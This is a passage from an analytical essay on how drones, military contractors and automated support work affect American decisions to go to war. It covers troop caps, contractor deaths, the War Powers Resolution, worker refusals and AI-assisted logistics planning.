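Later citations have similar problems. To support the idea that drones lead states to use force over more issues, Lin-Greenberg's 2022 article cites the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who argue mainly on ethical grounds, and a book by Michael Boyle. It then lists studies in which American presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Those studies are about which weapon people prefer once force is an option, so they don't show whether people would otherwise have chosen not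 to fight.

Gartzke and Walsh write that drones encourage the use of force where the risk of casualties would otherwise outweigh the benefits, citing Walsh and Schulzke's book. But in that book's experiments, drones raised support for using force only modestly compared with ground troops and showed no sign of creating moral hazard.

None of these studies tests autonomous weapons either, because people fly Predators and decide when to fire their missiles. The studies also don't compare how often countries with and without such weapons go to war. *The Remote Revolution* comes closest to supporting the claim. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to grow. An accurate version of the claim would be that Americans are somewhat more willing to support an attack by remotely piloted drones than by ground troops, and that autonomous weapons might have a similar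 or stronger effect.

### The moral dispute over cheaper force

Even if drones do make leaders more willing to use force, people disagree about whether that is a reason to avoid them. Kaag and Kreps think it is. They argue that citizens in a democracy hold leaders to account partly because they don't want soldiers to die. When a war puts no soldiers at risk, leaders no longer need the public's permission in practice, even if the law still requires it. Kaag and Kreps call this a moral hazard because the country that uses drones decides to take the risk while people in the target country bear it. Their argument resembles Kant's, except that citizens keep their say and technology spares them the costs of war.

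Bradley Strawser, also a philosopher, argues in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces have a duty to use drones in many cases. He reasons that it is wrong to order people to take deadly risks that aren't necessary for a good purpose. If a military action is justified and a drone can do it as well as a crewed aircraft, sending a pilot puts that person in unnecessary danger. On this view, it would be wrong to keep pilots at risk just to make politicians more careful about using force.

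Both positions could be right, because they concern different people's choices. A commander who has received a lawful order may owe it to the pilots to send a drone, while the public may still need some other way to restrain the government that gave the order. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed one, an international system that would require states to explain and justify their drone strikes. Strawser's argument also applies only to justified actions. If drones lead to more unjustified strikes, protecting the pilots does not excuse them.

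In *Robot Guardians* (2013), Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu question whether a lower threshold for using force is bad. They point out that governments sometimes fail to stop mass killing because they don't want to lose soldiers. If drones or other remotely operated weapons removed that fear, governments would carry out some rescues that they otherwise would not. A lower threshold would be harmful if it led mostly to unjust wars but might be good if it led mostly to justified ones.

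There is limited evidence that armed drones make humanitarian intervention more likely. Drones were used in the 2011 intervention in Libya, which began as an effort to protect civilians, but most strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were part of a campaign against militants. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, Americans preferred drones to ground troops whatever the purpose of the attack, but they supported humanitarian missions least and counterterrorism most. Drones may increase support for humanitarian missions, but not enough for leaders to launch them, while making it easier to launch missions that already had support.

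### How much carries over to support roles

Drones remove the pilot from danger but, as CBO's squadron figures showed, don't eliminate most of the jobs. The biggest change is where people work. Gartzke and Walsh note that drones need far fewer American personnel in the combat area. Remote planning and repair advice could similarly reduce the number of people there.

Automating support roles will probably have a smaller political effect than drones did. A drone replaces someone the public can easily picture, such as a pilot over enemy territory or a soldier landing by parachute. Supply work is rarely in the news, and when a president proposes an attack, few voters think about who will drive the trucks. In the survey experiments, drones increased public support for an attack compared with paratroopers but not compared with crewed aircraft, probably because people already thought the crews were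 safe. Most people probably think mechanics and clerks are at least as safe as pilots. If so, automating their work would hardly change public support for an attack, even if it saved lives.

The results on retaliation apply more directly to machines that an enemy can shoot at, but not to software that orders parts. If an enemy destroys a supply truck or refuelling aircraft with nobody aboard, there is less anger to drive a response. Partly automating a convoy would probably not have this effect. Lin-Greenberg's officers favoured a stronger response even when the pilot survived, so removing a truck's driver but keeping a gunman aboard might save a life without reducing the pressure to retaliate.

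Strawser's argument is also easier to accept for support roles. Some critics of drones want pilots to keep facing danger because the risk restrains politicians, but keeping truck drivers on mined roads for that reason would be strange. Kaag and Kreps's concern is weaker for these roles, because the infantry still face danger when convoys are automated.

Automated support could matter more when combined with drones. Drone pilots are out of danger, so the people still at risk in a drone campaign are mostly those who maintain the aircraft, load the missiles and protect the bases. Walsh points out that remote operations already reduce the number of troops abroad, whom local people may see as occupiers, and that host governments may want something in return for a base. If machines took over more of the work at those bases, a government could operate with even fewer people abroad and fewer favours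 from its allies, which would make it easier to continue a kind of war that already puts few of its own people at risk.

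## What hiring contractors for support work did to decisions to use force

Contractors are a closer precedent for automating military support work than armed drones, which replaced some of the people who attack. Since the 1990s, the United States has paid companies to cook, drive and repair for its forces abroad, replacing soldiers on a large scale. Official troop numbers don't include contractors, so a leader can fight with fewer people in uniform. Automation could have the same effect.

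### How the Army handed support to companies

The Army hires contractors for support work mainly through the Logistics Civil Augmentation Program (LOGCAP), under which it began signing contracts in 1992. It chooses a company in advance and orders services when troops deploy. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005) lists laundry, food, sanitation, housing, maintenance and power generation among these services. In Iraq the contractor also distributed fuel, stored ammunition and moved supplies around the theatre. *LOGCAP History*, a trade blog's account, cites CBO's finding that LOGCAP was the largest contract in the Iraq theatre, at $22 billion from 2003 to 2007.

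In 2008 the Army split the work among three companies that compete for each order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Logistical Support Contracts in Iraq* (2010) gives a ceiling of $5 billion a year for each company and $150 billion over the life of the contract.

American forces had always used some contractors, on average about one for every six soldiers, according to Schooner and Swan (2012), in *Dead Contractors*. In Iraq and Afghanistan the numbers were close to equal, and at times there were more contractors than troops. Peters (2021), in *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*, gives quarterly counts that begin in 2007:

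| Country and quarter | Troops | Contractors | Contractors who were US citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, summer 2007 (most troops) | 165,607 | 154,825 | 26,869 |
| Iraq, late 2007 (most contractors) | 161,783 | 163,591 | 31,325 |
| Afghanistan, early 2011 (most troops) | 99,800 | 90,339 | 20,413 |
| Afghanistan, early 2012 (most contractors) | 88,200 | 117,227 | 34,765 |
| Afghanistan, early 2016 | 8,730 | 28,626 | 9,640 |

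These figures cover everyone working on Pentagon contracts in the two countries, including guards, builders and interpreters as well as LOGCAP staff.

Counting only troops makes recent wars look smaller than earlier ones. KPBS (2009) reported that about 280,000 service members were in Iraq, Afghanistan and neighbouring countries that September, compared with more than 500,000 in Vietnam at the peak of that war. With contractors included, the 2009 total was 522,230. Soldiers did most of the cooking, driving and guarding in Vietnam, so the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan together took about as many people in 2009 as Vietnam did at its peak.

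### Troop caps and the missing mechanics

A troop cap, which the Pentagon calls a force management level, limits how many uniformed Americans can be in a country. Planners normally work out what force a mission needs, but a cap sets the size of the force first. The Obama administration used caps to shrink the force in Afghanistan, setting a limit of 9,800 and then about 8,400 for 2017.

The caps did not cover contractors, which gave the Army a reason to leave its own support troops at home. An Army combat aviation brigade, which flies helicopters, can have more than 2,800 people, including mechanics, and sending them all would have used more than a quarter of a 9,800 cap. Federal News Network reports that in 2015 the 101st Combat Aviation Brigade sent just over 800 people and left about 2,000 behind, many of them mechanics. The few mechanics who went only helped launch and recover aircraft,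 and contractors did all the repairs. Later brigades did the same. General John Nicholson, the American commander in Afghanistan, said in 2017 that he had hired contractors, at greater expense, because the cap had kept a brigade's mechanics at Fort Riley in Kansas (*Army Aviation Brigade Deploys to Afghanistan Minus Mechanics* (2017)).

Lieutenant General Kevin Mangum, an Army training commander, put the cost of these contractors at around $100 million for 2016 (Cox, *Deploying Incomplete Units to Afghanistan Hurts Readiness*, 2016). Jim Dubik, a retired general, gave a similar figure at a December 2016 hearing (House Armed Services Committee, *Force Management Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan; Readiness and Strategic Considerations*, 2017). Aviators he knew had told him by phone that a brigade's aircraft needed 400 to 500 contract mechanics. At $100 million, that is $200,000 to $250,000 per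 mechanic, and the Army was still paying the soldiers at home. Dubik warned against treating his figures as authoritative, and Cary Russell, the GAO official at the hearing, said his agency had not studied the cost.

The mechanics at home had few aircraft to work on, so they lost skills. Mangum told Congress that this loss of skills, not a lack of parts, was why aviation brigades were missing their readiness targets. Sergeants arriving for Army courses knew significantly less about managing maintenance than those who had arrived two or three years earlier. An Army document quoted by SOFREP warned that brigades might later be unable to support themselves in places where contractors can't go.

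Commanders also lost flexibility. Dubik said contractors did their assigned jobs well, but their duties were fixed, while a cook or clerk in uniform can guard a convoy if needed. Changing a police-training contract in Iraq in 2008 took him eight months.

Hiring contractors was one of several ways to work within the troop caps. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016) also describes heavier use of airstrikes, special forces, allied armies and staff on temporary duty. In August 2017 the Pentagon began to count temporary staff and some other groups in its official total for Afghanistan, and the reported number of troops rose from 8,300 to 11,100. A few months later it stopped publishing the figure.

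The share of contractors hired because of the caps is harder to establish. In Afghanistan there were 1.3 contractors for each soldier in early 2012 and 3.3 in early 2016, but the number of contractors fell by three-quarters over those years. Bases need guards and generators even when they house few soldiers, so the ratio could rise in any withdrawal. Peters finds it difficult to tell whether the higher ratio supports Nicholson's statement that contractors were replacing soldiers. The helicopter mechanics are a much clearer case, because the Army had trained people for the job and left them in the United States.

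### Deaths that few people heard about

Contractors also died in large numbers. Schooner and Swan compared the military's death toll from 2001 to 2011 with insurance claims for dead contractors:

| | Troops killed | Contractors killed | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 4,474 | 1,560 | 26% |
| Afghanistan | 1,849 | 1,095 | 37% |
| Both | 6,323 | 2,655 | 30% |

Contractors were 4 percent of the dead in 2003 and 48 percent in 2011. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, support work was nearly as dangerous as military service. There were about as many contractors as troops, and 806 contractors and 913 troops died.

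The number of contractor deaths is uncertain. American law required employers to report deaths to the Labor Department, which recorded them as insurance claims and did not try to count war deaths. Many foreign workers' families may not have known they could claim, but the claims also include people who worked for civilian agencies and deaths unrelated to the war. Some of the rise after 2008 may come from better reporting. Congress told the Pentagon in 2008 to track dead and wounded contractors, but GAO found three years later that companies were not routinely entering the information.

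The press also gave contractors little coverage. Deborah Avant and Lee Sigelman's *Private Security and Democracy* (2010) compared how private forces and the military affect a democracy. According to Schooner and Swan, Avant and Sigelman found one piece on private security companies for every 47 on the military in the New York Times, and one for every 27 in a St. Louis newspaper. When Avant and Sigelman interviewed ten people about the use of contractors in Iraq, nine asked, without prompting, whether contractors were really being used there.

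People seem to care about contractors' deaths when they hear of them. In an experiment that Avant described in UCI News' *Guns for hire* (2007), Americans felt just as sad and angry about the deaths of private security workers in Iraq as about those of soldiers. This is evidence against the view of Jon Michaels, a law professor whom Schooner and Swan quote, that Americans identify much more with their troops. But the experiment measured feelings, and people can be sad about a death without turning against the war. It also concerned armed guards, who were in the news at the time. Most contractors were foreigners in less visible jobs, whose deaths might have moved Americans less.

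Even full reporting of contractor deaths would probably have changed public opinion only slightly. Under Mueller's formula, adding those deaths to the toll of both wars would have lowered support by a little over two percentage points, assuming that the number of wounded rose in proportion. That estimate is probably too high, because Mueller derived the formula from American military casualties.

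### Whether contractors made leaders readier to fight

Schooner and Swan argue that contractors make a war look less deadly to voters. Voters judge a war partly by military deaths, so when contractors die in soldiers' place, voters support the war more than they otherwise would. Avant and de Nevers (2011), in *Military Contractors & the American Way of War*, add that governments can use private companies to pursue aims that the public does not support. Contractors could make it easier to use force in these ways, but neither argument shows that they led a president to do so. Schooner and Swan say they found nothing to suggest that military planners hired contractors to reduce troop deaths.

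The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is weak evidence that contractors make governments more willing to go to war. According to GAO, the Army command responsible for the region made no plans to use LOGCAP for its forces in Iraq until May, although Army guidance called for early planning. If the U.S. government had gone to war because contractors made it cheap, it would probably have planned to use them beforehand. But it may have assumed they would be available, as they had been in the Balkans.

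By 2011 the American military could hardly fight without contractors. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, told a commission, "We're simply not going to go to war without contractors." But this dependence is not evidence that contractors encourage war. Armies also depend on fuel, and that doesn't show that having fuel leads governments to go to war.

Contractors may also have made the need to call up reservists less of a restraint on using force, because they can do some of the support work that the Army placed in reserve units after Vietnam. The effect was limited in Iraq, where the government called up many reservists anyway.

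The evidence is stronger for prolonging a war. In July 2016, President Obama decided to keep 8,400 troops in Afghanistan the following year instead of cutting the force to 5,500. Mechanics employed by contractors let him keep helicopters flying under a lower troop cap than the operation would otherwise have needed. Without them, he could have raised the cap, flown fewer missions or withdrawn sooner. Flying fewer missions or withdrawing sooner would have meant less use of force, but no public evidence shows which of the three he would have chosen.

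Austin Scott, a Republican congressman who criticized the caps, told Mangum's hearing that some political strategist had decided a lower troop number would be popular. Dubik said that setting a cap without a proper discussion of strategy tends to produce a force that won't fail but is unlikely to succeed, and that this was prolonging the war. In February 2017, Nicholson called the war a stalemate, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Situation in Afghanistan* (2017). These critics mostly wanted a larger force or more discretion for commanders, so they were not arguing that contractors had made it too easy to fight. Still, their account fits the idea that contractors help a government continue a war it is unwilling either to win or to end.

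Carter Ham, another retired general at the December hearing, defended troop caps, saying they keep a mission from growing without approval. Contractors weaken that check because they let an operation grow while the troop count stays the same. The War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on unauthorised military action, similarly covers the armed forces but not hired civilians.

### How machines would differ

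When a company's driver replaces a soldier, someone still faces the danger, and a government can leave that driver's death out of its count. A driverless truck has no driver to be killed. That makes automation easier to defend than contracting, but it also removes a possible remedy. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish contractor deaths alongside military ones, which might change some voters' minds about a war, but disclosure can't have that effect when there are no driver deaths to report.

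About four-fifths of the contractors in Iraq in late 2007 were not American citizens. Contracting companies have to find workers, fly them in, and house and feed them. Machines need none of this, but they do need people to repair them, who may also be contractors. The Afghan air force relied on contractors for maintenance. As American troops prepared to leave, SIGAR, the American inspector general for spending on Afghanistan, warned that the air force might lose the support it needed if the contractors left too.

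The Pentagon pays contractors mostly while a war lasts but buys machines beforehand, so a leader deciding whether to fight may treat the machines' price as already paid. That could make the war look cheaper. Russell told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon spent $16 billion on contracts in Afghanistan in 2011 alone. But an army can hire thousands of cooks and drivers within months of starting an unplanned war, and it can't build thousands of robots that quickly.

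Automating support work would do some of the same harm to the Army as contracting it out. Like a contracted cook, a robot that serves meals can't guard a convoy, and mechanics who rely on software to find faults may lose the skill to find them without it.

For the United States, automating support may change leaders' decisions less than contracting did, because contractors already do many of the jobs that machines would take over. Replacing a contractor with a driverless truck on the road from Kuwait may save a life, but it doesn't lower the troop count or prevent a death that voters were likely to hear about. Automation would have a greater political effect where soldiers still do the work, or in a country that has never hired contractors on this scale.

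## Laws, legislatures and refusals that depend on people being sent

The War Powers Resolution, the main American law against unauthorised wars, has much the same weakness as troop caps. It applies when a president sends members of the armed forces into fighting, and two administrations have argued that it doesn't apply when those troops are in little danger. Automating support work could make that argument easier to defend. It could also replace workers who sometimes delay a war by refusing to do their jobs.

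### What the War Powers Resolution requires

Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War. A president who introduces armed forces "into hostilities" without a declaration of war, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report it to Congress in writing within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the deadline. Up to 30 more days are available if the troops need them to withdraw safely. If the president fails to report, the 60 days start when the report was due.

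Sending troops equipped for combat into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging such a force already there, also requires a report but doesn't start the 60-day clock. The reporting rule for sending troops exempts deployments that relate only to supply, replacement, repair or training, so the law already treats some support work more lightly than combat.

Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. The House committee report on the bill, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), included confrontations in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In 1975 government lawyers offered Congress a narrower meaning, in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Under that meaning, a country that attacks from beyond the enemy's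 reach may never be in hostilities.

The War Powers Resolution also covers some help to foreign armies. Under section 8(c), introducing armed forces includes assigning their members to "command, coordinate, participate in the movement of, or accompany" foreign forces that are fighting. Assigning an American officer to plan an ally's wartime convoys, or ride in them, can count as introducing forces even if the officer never fires a shot. But the section refers to "members" of the armed forces, which presumably means people and not automated systems.

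### The argument from low risk

The United States and its allies began bombing Libya in March 2011 to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO. After that it mostly supplied intelligence and refuelled other countries' aircraft, though it also bombed air defences and fired missiles from Predator drones. Congress had not authorised the operation by 20 May, when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised operations ran out, but President Obama continued it.

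Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because it was limited in four ways:

- **Mission.** American forces were supporting a NATO campaign to protect civilians.
- **Exposure.** No Americans had become casualties, and they were not exchanging fire with Libyan forces.
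- **Escalation.** With no ground troops in Libya, the operation was unlikely to grow into a larger war.
- **Means.** American strikes were few compared with those in Kosovo in 1999.

Koh said that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four had been missing.

Most of the senators disagreed, according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011). Richard Lugar said that the United States would regard anyone who gave al-Qaeda similar help as taking part in hostilities. Bob Corker said that on Koh's reasoning, even dropping a nuclear bomb on Libya might not count as hostilities. Corker's objection is unfair to Koh's full argument, since a nuclear bomb is not a limited means, but it is a good objection to any argument that relies only on the attackers' safety. Koh accepted that Congress might need to rewrite the law because drones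 allow attacks from a distance.

The committee later approved a text, quoted in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), that called the American operations in Libya hostilities. The text lists intelligence and logistical support alongside the drone strikes, so it doesn't settle whether the support alone would have counted as hostilities.

Koh also had to address section 8(c), because American officers held senior posts in the NATO command directing other countries' attacks. He argued that such assignments require a report but don't start the 60-day clock. Otherwise, he said, Congress would have to pass a law to let a single soldier keep helping a foreign army. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, had thought the section damaging to the administration but found this answer fairly effective. If Koh is right, support for an ally's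 war never starts the clock by itself, whether people or machines provide it.

Presidents had avoided the War Powers Resolution's deadline before, even when American troops were dying. In Lebanon in 1983, attacks killed four Marines and wounded several dozen, but the Reagan administration still denied that American forces were in hostilities. Congress then passed a law declaring that the clock for the deadline had started, though it authorised the mission for another 18 months. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* calls this a rare victory for Congress. The deaths did not change the administration's legal position, but they probably helped persuade Congress to act, and Congress would have had less reason to do so if machines had done the Marines' work.

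The second Trump administration relied more heavily on low risk to U.S. forces, which had been only one of Koh's four points. On 2 September 2025 it began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. As the 60 days were running out, a senior official told the Washington Examiner that the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way" (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*). Most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hit back.

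Just Security points out that the administration had reported the first boat strike to Congress under the War Powers Resolution. Because the boats were in international waters, only the hostilities rule fits among the resolution's three reporting rules. If so, the administration treated the strikes as hostilities in September but not in November. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, adds that presidents reported earlier strikes that put few Americans at risk, including those on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018. These reports are weaker evidence, because presidents often don't specify which rule they are reporting under.

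The strikes continued for months. In June 2026, civil rights groups were still asking a court to release the Justice Department opinion that justifies them (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, 2026). A year after the first strike, senior House Democrats introduced another resolution to end the campaign (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

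### Refuelling in the Yemen war

Congress has at least once treated support work as hostilities. From 2015 the United States helped a Saudi-led coalition fight the Houthi movement in Yemen by refuelling its aircraft and assisting with targeting. In 2019 both chambers passed *S. J. Res. 7*, directing the president to withdraw American forces from the war. The resolution defined hostilities to include "in-flight refueling of non-United States aircraft" on missions in Yemen. It also placed refuelling and targeting help under section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution.

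The resolution had little practical effect. President Trump vetoed it, and LegiScan's *US SJR7* (2019) records that the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, short of the required two-thirds. The administration's statement, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Directing the Removal of United States Armed Forces from Hostilities*, called the American role "limited support" and indicated that the refuelling had already stopped. The definition also applied only to Yemen, and Congress explicitly exempted intelligence sharing, even though intelligence may contribute more to an airstrike than fuel does.

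### A ceasefire as the argument in Iran

In the Iran war the administration couldn't easily say that Americans were safe, because 13 had died by the 60-day deadline. It argued instead that the hostilities had ended. Trump had reported the war on 2 March, so the deadline fell on 1 May. That day he wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026).

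Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, describes several problems with this argument. American ships had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April one of them fired on an Iranian vessel to disable it. The law also covers imminent hostilities, and Trump was threatening to resume the attack. But the argument had precedents, including the clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, when the Reagan administration reported each incident separately so that the 60 days never ran out.

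Trump told Congress on 10 July that the fighting had resumed. If the ceasefire had ended the first 60-day period, a second one would have run out in early September. In November, Congress was still voting on whether to end the war.

These votes show how little Congress could do even with a majority. The War Powers Resolution lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which the president can't veto. Both chambers passed one in June, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such measures must go to the president. In practice Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber, enough to override a veto.

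More deaths didn't produce more votes to withdraw, and party mattered much more than casualties, as it did in the polls. The House voted for withdrawal again on 23 July, by 214 to 208, days after four soldiers had died. Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026) reports that the four Republicans who joined the Democrats were the same four as in previous votes. In the Senate, support fell from 50 votes in June to 48 in November, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026), while the official death toll rose from 13 to 23. Two Republicans missed the June vote, so the real change may have been smaller.

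Automating support can't do much to loosen a legal limit that presidents already get around. Executive Functions argues that the law still has some influence because it forces members of Congress to debate and vote on a war. Members would find it harder to force a vote on an operation the president doesn't have to report.

### Support from machines with nobody in the war zone

The War Powers Resolution doesn't mention machines, and courts have never enforced its deadline. What follows is therefore inference from the wording.

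If the United States sends infantry or pilots into combat, automating their supply makes no legal difference, because the troops who fight already start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. Automation matters more when the United States only supports another country's war, as in Yemen, because replacing the people who provide that support could leave no Americans in the war.

| Help to a foreign force that is fighting | Government's 1975 definition | Section 8(c) | Congress's 2019 Yemen definition |
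|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed tanker refuels its aircraft | Not hostilities | Arguable if an American flies the tanker remotely; doubtful if it flies itself | Probably hostilities |
| Driverless trucks carry its ammunition | Not hostilities | Arguable if American staff direct the trucks | Not mentioned |
| Software in the United States suggests targets | Not hostilities | Arguable if American staff coordinate the attacks | Unclear, because intelligence sharing is exempt |

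Section 8(c) may still apply to some remote work. An American in Virginia can coordinate a foreign army's movements but probably cannot accompany it. As software does more of the coordinating, fewer people have assignments that fit the wording, until perhaps one officer supervises the whole system. Koh thought it absurd for one person's assignment to start the clock, and by the same reasoning that officer's assignment would not start it.

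Congress might at least learn of attacks on the machines. Anderson describes a 2023 reporting rule that covers any incident in which American forces are involved in an attack, including a defensive one. If an enemy shot down an uncrewed tanker, the president might have to report it, but the report wouldn't start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock.

The change from current practice would still be modest, because presidents have already used crewed tankers to support the wars in Libya and Yemen for longer than 60 days. Automation would mainly weaken Congress's 2019 reply, because it relied partly on section 8(c)'s reference to members of the armed forces.

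### Defining hostilities by what happens to the target

Some members of Congress want to define hostilities by the force used, wherever the people using it are. The National Security Powers Act, which Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, would have covered lethal force by or against American forces, including remote and intermittent attacks. It would also have cut the 60-day limit to 20 days, but it did not become law. In a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, suggested adding a definition of hostilities to the annual defence bill.

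The history of the law supports a broader definition. The Cipher Brief's *Trump's Latest Military Campaign Tests the Limits of Presidential War Powers* argues that the Vietnam War began with small operations, first by advisers and later from the air, that put few Americans at risk. The American force then grew from about 25,000 in 1964 to almost 500,000 in 1967. If Congress passed the law to stop wars from growing in this way, it makes little sense to exempt an operation because it does not yet put many Americans at risk. Koh read the same history differently, and thought that Congress in 1973 was mainly concerned with the safety of American troops and the risk of trapping them in a long war.

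Koh also defended the vagueness of "hostilities". Senator Jacob Javits, a main sponsor of the law, had accepted that the word was vague and wanted to leave some judgment to the president. Koh warned that a rigid rule could end an operation automatically when Congress failed to act, which in Libya might have left civilians unprotected. The Cipher Brief raises a constitutional objection to the time limit. If the president has the power to use force on day 59, it is hard to explain how a statute removes that power on day 61.

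A definition based on harm to the target would work well for the boat strikes but badly for support, because a tanker or a maintenance program only helps someone else to kill. Congress would have to add a rule about helping others, and a broad one might also cover routine shipments of ammunition to a friendly country. A narrower rule could name particular kinds of help, such as refuelling aircraft on combat missions, as the Yemen resolution did. It would need to cover uncrewed tankers explicitly.

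Any definition also needs someone to enforce it. Courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a particular injury, and the Brookings speakers agreed that service members have the best claim to sue over an unauthorised war. Anderson notes that during the Vietnam War, courts consistently let service members who faced deployment bring such cases. The lawsuits did not stop the war, because judges took Congress's continued funding as approval. Still, a war supported only by machines would have no soldiers under orders to go there, so it would lack the most plausible people to challenge it in court.

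### Workers who refuse

Support workers can also refuse to take part without going to court. In May 1920, London dockers refused to load munitions onto the Jolly George, a ship bound for Poland, which was fighting Soviet Russia. The ship sailed without them. That August, when the British government seemed ready to enter the war on Poland's side, trade unions and the Labour Party threatened a general strike, and Britain stayed out. The threat may have influenced the decision, but the government also had little public support for another war, and Poland soon defeated the Soviet army outside Warsaw.

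Other refusals had narrower effects:

| Refusal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst, leaks a secret Pentagon study of the Vietnam War, 1971 | American troops were already withdrawing; their combat role lasted until 1973 |
| Rolls-Royce workers in Scotland won't overhaul engines for Chile's air force, 1974 | The engines stayed at the factory for about four years; Chile's military government remained |
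| Two Scottish train drivers won't move ammunition before the Iraq war, 2003 | Britain joined the invasion |
| Google employees protest and some resign over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, 2018 | Google left; the programme continued |
| Dockers near Marseille won't load machine-gun parts for Israel, 2025 | The ship left without the parts |

In these cases refusal usually stopped or delayed a particular cargo, repair or contract. Only the threatened general strike of 1920 has a good claim to have changed a government's decision about war. These few cases can't show how often refusal works. People remember dramatic refusals and forget most failures, and a government may quietly drop a plan because it expects workers to object.

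People can refuse only if they know what they are handling and can bear the consequences. American soldiers and federal employees can't legally strike, so dockers, railway workers and contractors have more freedom to refuse as a group. Automating a port could therefore remove more of this restraint on the use of force than automating an army warehouse. Leaks depend less on the right to strike than on how many people see the documents, and software that writes plans or sorts intelligence reduces that number.

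Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, makes an argument about soldiers similar to Craycraft's about mass armies. Robots can't dodge the draft, desert or mutiny, so as governments replace soldiers with machines, he expects citizens to lose their leverage to the companies that make the machines. He writes mostly about robots that fight, but companies that make planning or maintenance software could gain similar leverage.

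Companies have refused military work or disputed its terms, with mixed results. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and the programme has grown from a $70 million contract to one worth $1.5 billion. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disputed the Pentagon's terms for using its models, including in autonomous weapons. American forces continued to use its model Claude during the strikes on Iran, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that label in September, according to a November 2026 account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A supplier that objects to a war can be harder to replace than a crew of dockers, but a government can punish the supplier, and a competitor may want the contract.

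## Faster logistics planning and the limits of speed

A president who needs months to prepare for a war gives Congress, allies and voters months to object, whatever the law requires. AI tools are now shortening the part of that preparation spent planning how to move and supply a force. The effect on decisions to use force depends on how much of the delay comes from planning and how much from waiting for ships, fuel and missiles, which software cannot produce.

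### How logistics estimates enter a decision

Before a leader can choose among military options, planners estimate what a force can move, when it will arrive and how long its supplies will last. Gillett, in *The Role of Logistics in Deterrence*, writes that moving five divisions and ten air wings from the United States means shipping about a million tons, which takes a month or more even in ideal conditions. In a crisis, American ground forces already in the western Pacific would use 300 to 600 tons of supplies a day and air units another 2,500 to 3,500 tons, for a total of 84,000 to 123,000 tons over 30 days.

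These estimates affect which options a leader sees. If the fuel in a region would last ten days, planners will present a month-long air campaign as possible only after more fuel arrives. If they find another port to bring fuel through, they can offer the campaign now. Planners also leave a margin for what they don't know, so when they can't tell how many missiles are fit to fire, they assume fewer. Better data may remove that caution, but it may also remove an option by showing that the missiles aren't there.

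### The build-up before the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within a week President George H. W. Bush sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia. In October, military planners showed Bush a plan to attack with the one army corps he had sent and warned that it was risky. A safer attack needed a second corps from Germany, which meant waiting into the new year. Bush announced the reinforcements on 8 November.

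While the tanks were at sea, opponents of the war had time to make their case. In late November two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe and David Jones, advised a Senate committee to give economic sanctions more time to work. The UN Security Council authorised force on 29 November but gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. On 9 January Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister in Geneva. Three days later Congress authorised the war, by 250 votes to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate. Bombing began on 17 January, 168 days after the invasion.

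The delay didn't prevent the war, but the Senate resolution authorizing it would have failed if three senators had changed sides. Transport caused only part of the delay, since Bush also needed allies and UN support. The build-up may even have made him more likely to fight, because an army of that size couldn't wait in the desert indefinitely.

American planners in this build-up used an AI program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to schedule transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says the program took hours to produce plans that would have taken weeks with older methods. The build-up still took nearly six months, because most of that time went into loading, sailing and unloading.

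### Transportation Command in the Iran war

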